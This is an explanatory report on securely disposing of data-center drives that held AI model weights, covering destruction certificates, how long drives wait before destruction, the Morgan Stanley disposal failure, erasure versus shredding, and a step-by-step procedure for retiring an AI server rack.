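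A certificate of destruction proves only that someone signed a statement about a particular serial number. It is good evidence that the drive was destroyed if the signers read the number from the drive itself and watched that drive go into the machine. If they copied the number from a list, they may have destroyed a different drive.

Checking certificates also won't reveal a drive that never reached the machine. A company might hold 1,000 perfect certificates after removing 1,003 drives. In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard say that an organization needs records of when each device arrived and when it left its last place of use. The company must therefore start with its list of drives and look for a certificate for each one, because everything would appear complete if it started with the certificates.

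For erasure, the draft distinguishes between verification, which checks whether the command finished properly, and validation, which determines whether the data is gone. A shredder that runs without errors but leaves pieces 50 percent too large would pass verification but fail validation. The draft doesn't require reading samples from an erased drive unless the organization's rules do. Chandramouli and colleagues listed what counts as proof of sanitization among their open questions.

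### Between removal and destruction

A drive is easy to steal once it has been removed from its server. It fits in a pocket, its disappearance won't trigger a server alert, and nobody is expecting to receive it. The longer destruction is delayed, the more drives accumulate alongside it.

The table shows how quickly this happens at the site with 125,000 drives, which removes about 2.7 failed cache drives a day.

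| How often staff destroy drives | Longest wait | Cache drives in the container just before destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 1 day | About 3 |
| Every week | 7 days | About 19 |
| Every 30 days | 30 days | About 81 |

With daily destruction runs, the number of drives waiting almost never reaches the 22 or so that a thief would need, on average, to assemble the model. Enough drives would nearly always accumulate between monthly runs, if they were readable. Shortening the wait from a month to a day may therefore help more than using a stronger container.

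The location of the machine largely determines how often staff can use it.

| Place | Who handles the drives | What the two witnesses have to do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own machine on site | Company staff | Walk to the machine and watch | The company has to buy and maintain it |
| Contractor's truck at the loading dock | Staff, then the contractor for a few minutes | Watch each drive go in | The truck's shredder may cut too coarsely for flash |
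| Contractor's plant | The contractor, for hours or days | Travel with the load and stay until the last drive is gone | The longest wait, mostly outside the company's control |

For drives that held model weights, an approved disintegrator inside the guarded area is the best choice, and a large site can easily justify one. Off-site destruction is sometimes necessary, since few data centers could burn heat-assisted disks at 670 °C. In that case, two couriers should go with the drives and watch the destruction. The draft of Revision 2 suggests cryptographically erasing a device before sending it to a sanitization facility, so that a theft in transit would do less harm.

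### Morgan Stanley and the moving company

The best-documented disposal failure shows what can happen when nobody from the company watches. In 2016, Morgan Stanley's wealth management business closed two data centers, in Poughkeepsie, New York, and Columbus, Ohio, and had hired a moving company with no experience in destroying data. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022) describes what followed, in findings that Morgan Stanley neither admitted nor denied.

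Under the contract, a specialist firm working with the mover would wipe the equipment and resell it. The mover stopped using the specialist early in the project and began selling unwiped drives to another company, which Morgan Stanley had never vetted. That company resold the drives, believing someone had already wiped them. The mover handled about 4,900 devices. Many held no data, but some were storage units containing about 1,000 hard drives.

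Morgan Stanley should have noticed the change from the paperwork. The specialist had recorded each device in a database that Morgan Stanley could open at any time, and those entries stopped. The new buyer issued "certificates of indemnification", in which it confirmed only that it had taken possession of the equipment and the risk of losing it. The mover emailed them to Morgan Stanley and called them certificates of destruction. Morgan Stanley did not review them and kept paying for wiping that was not being done.

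In October 2017, an information technology consultant in Oklahoma wrote to Morgan Stanley to say that he had bought some of its drives through an online auction and could read the data. Most of the drives are still missing, though the firm recovered 14 more in June 2021. Thirteen of those held at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information in total.

Other details in the order are especially relevant to AI hardware:

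- **Split data.** The storage units spread each file across several drives, as AI servers often do. Morgan Stanley's policy was to avoid moving several drives from one unit together unless the transport was secure, but the mover took the units with all their drives in place. A buyer could get a complete set.
- **Late encryption.** In a separate program, the firm lost 42 devices from branch offices. They could encrypt data, but staff hadn't turned encryption on until 2018, and a flaw meant that it then protected only newly written data. Cryptographic erase would have left the older data readable.
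- **Serial numbers.** For 61 servers in New Jersey, Morgan Stanley and the mover recorded different serial numbers for the same 244 drives, because each drive had more than one. By the time anyone noticed, the drives were gone, and the firm needed the manufacturers' help to match them.
- **Waiting time.** The firm's rules allowed backup tapes to spend at most 24 hours at a vendor before destruction. None of the 40,000 tapes that the mover handled met the firm's rules. For 8,000 of them, the only evidence of destruction is an email that gives no certificate and disputes the lot number.

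In its *Consent Order* (2020), the OCC, which regulates national banks, fined Morgan Stanley $60 million for poor oversight of the vendor and an inadequate inventory. The SEC fined the company another $35 million in September 2022. Resource Recycling (2022) reported that Morgan Stanley also agreed to a $68.2 million settlement with customers and to hire a firm to look for lost devices. By then the company had notified about 15 million people.

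If two Morgan Stanley employees had been at the destruction site, they would have discovered in the first week that nothing was being destroyed. The firm had sensible rules for its tapes and access to the records it needed. But its staff accepted documents from the mover they were supposed to be checking, and in 2017 they lowered its risk rating from moderate to low.

### Should a company destroy a working drive?

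Many storage engineers think organizations shred too many drives. *Storage Sanitization* (Suhler, 2024) recommends purging drives for reuse or taking them apart for recycling, to keep shredded devices out of landfills. Hatfield adds that shredding prevents people from recovering rare-earth magnets and other valuable materials. According to Chandramouli and colleagues, destruction is the most certain method but is expensive and wasteful, and many organizations are becoming less willing to use it.

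Erasure also has a security advantage because a company can erase a drive while it is still in the rack, but destruction usually requires moving it first. The Morgan Stanley drives could have been auctioned without exposing data if the firm had properly erased them before the mover arrived.

The argument for destruction is that outsiders can't easily check whether a drive has erased itself. A drive that reports success may still have a flaw, like those researchers found in 2019 in the encryption of self-encrypting drives. Even Cigent's *Verified Storage Device Sanitization as a Reliable Alternative to Device Destruction*, which favors erasure, acknowledges that standard erase commands often gave inconsistent results in studies. Cigent sells erasure products and SEM sells shredders, so neither is neutral. Failed drives that can't accept an erase command also have to be destroyed.

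The large cloud companies mix the two approaches. Google's infrastructure security overview describes a multistep erasure process with two independent checks before an encrypted drive leaves the company's custody, and on-site shredding for drives that don't pass. Microsoft's Azure documentation describes wiping drives in line with SP 800-88 and destroying those it can't wipe. Amazon states that it uses the techniques in SP 800-88 and keeps media that held customer data under its control until it has finished applying them. It doesn't specify whether a given drive is erased or destroyed, and SP 800-88 covers both. Of the three companies' procedures, Google's two checks come closest to a two-person rule.

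Reuse is a good default for these companies because most of their drives hold encrypted fragments of many customers' data. Model weights are different because one failed erasure could release something worth billions of dollars. The savings from reuse are also small. For illustration, if a retired rack has 32 accelerators that sell for $10,000 each and 40 drives that sell for $200 each, the drives would bring in $8,000 of the $328,000 total, or about 2 percent.

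An AI company should erase and then destroy any drive that held the weights of a current model. It can avoid some waste by reusing working drives inside the same enclave until they wear out. Drives that held only public models or ordinary office files can go to a new owner after purging.

### Retiring an AI rack

Suppose a company retires a rack with four servers like NVIDIA's DGX B300. Together they have 32 accelerators, 32 cache drives and eight boot drives. Staff replaced three cache drives during the rack's life.

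#### Account for every drive

The register should list 43 drives: the 40 now in the rack and the three that failed earlier. Before shutting down the servers, staff record each one's drive serial numbers and check whether encryption is on. They compare these results with the register and look for destruction certificates for the three failed drives. If a certificate is missing, an investigation starts immediately, while the people who did that repair may still remember it.

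The company should decide in advance which of the serial numbers on a drive it will use to identify that drive, to avoid Morgan Stanley's problem. A photograph of each drive's label, taken at removal, would show all the numbers.

#### Erase the keys

Two qualified people approve the erasure after confirming that the company has copied anything it needs to keep. Their approval also guards against sending the erase command to the wrong rack, which would wipe a working system.

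The drives then replace their media keys, and an administrator deletes the matching keys from the key server and its backups. If a server keeps its drive passwords in its TPM, staff should erase the drives before clearing the TPM, because they may need the passwords to issue the erase command. Any drive that doesn't respond goes on a separate list, and two people stay with it from removal to destruction.

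#### Remove and destroy the drives

Staff disconnect the power, hold down each server's power button to drain any remaining power, and wait an hour. This follows the NSA's rule for ordinary memory, and the memory in accelerators works on the same principle.

Two people then remove all 40 drives. The eight boot drives are the easiest to miss because they are small and sit inside the case. Both people check each serial number against the list and take the drives straight to the disintegrator. They watch every drive go in, check that nothing is stuck in the machine, and sign the certificates. If the machine breaks down halfway, they put the remaining drives in sealed bags and place them in the locked container.

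#### Clear or destroy the other parts

Manufacturers can often supply a statement of volatility, which lists the memory in a product and whether that memory keeps its data without power. Staff should get one for every type of part before the company promises anything to a buyer.

| Part | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Accelerator | Check that any lasting memory holds only firmware, remove the chip from the list of trusted devices, then sell it |
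| Ordinary memory module | Sell it after the hour without power |
| Battery-backed memory module | Destroy it, because it may have saved data to flash |
| TPM | Erase its keys, and destroy it if it comes out of the server |
| Management controller | Remove passwords and certificates, then destroy the replaceable module |
| Simple network card | Reset its settings and sell it |
| Network card with its own storage | Purge the storage, or destroy the card if nobody can confirm the result |
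| Case, cables and power supplies | Look in every drive bay and slot, then sell or recycle them |

The controllers and network cards that the company destroys are cheap compared with the accelerators. A defense contractor would have less choice, because the NSA's rules require it to disintegrate or burn any flash chip that held classified data, even one soldered to a valuable board.

#### Release the accelerators

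Someone who took no part in the removal opens each server and confirms that the drives are gone. Two people then compare the accelerators' serial numbers with the sales list and sign the release. The buyer's truck shouldn't arrive until they have finished, because a waiting driver would put pressure on them to skip the last few servers. The company closes the rack's record only when all 43 drives have a certificate and every other part has a recorded destination.
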